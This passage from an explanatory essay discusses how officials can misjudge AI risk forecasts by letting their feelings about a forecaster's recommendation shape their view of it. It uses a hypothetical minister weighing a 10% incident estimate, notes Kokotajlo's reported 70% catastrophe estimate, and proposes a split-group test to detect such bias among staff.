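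It is also a mistake to reject a forecast because it comes with an unwelcome recommendation. Aschenbrenner's plan for a race and the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown assume nearly the same date for superintelligence, so disliking either plan is not a reason to doubt that date.

Suppose one of the minister's officials dislikes regulation and decides that the adviser's 10% is really about 2%. That is below the 5.6% threshold for someone who thinks an incident is 30 times as bad as the rule. The official can now cite the 2% as a reason to reject the rule, even though that figure came from the official's opposition to it.

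Some suspicion is fair, because an adviser who wants a particular law may exaggerate the danger. Kokotajlo's scenario came out more than a year before Plan A, so he didn't write it to promote that plan, but he was already very worried. The Star reports that in 2024 he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. His scored or graded predictions deserve more trust than that figure because nobody can check it yet.

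The evidence that officials make these opposite mistakes is only anecdotal, but the minister could test her own staff. She could give them all the same evidence and the same 10% forecast, then tell half that the adviser recommends the testing rule and half that the adviser recommends better cyber defences for hospitals. If the two groups' estimates of the risk differ greatly, at least one group is letting the recommendation affect its view of the forecast.
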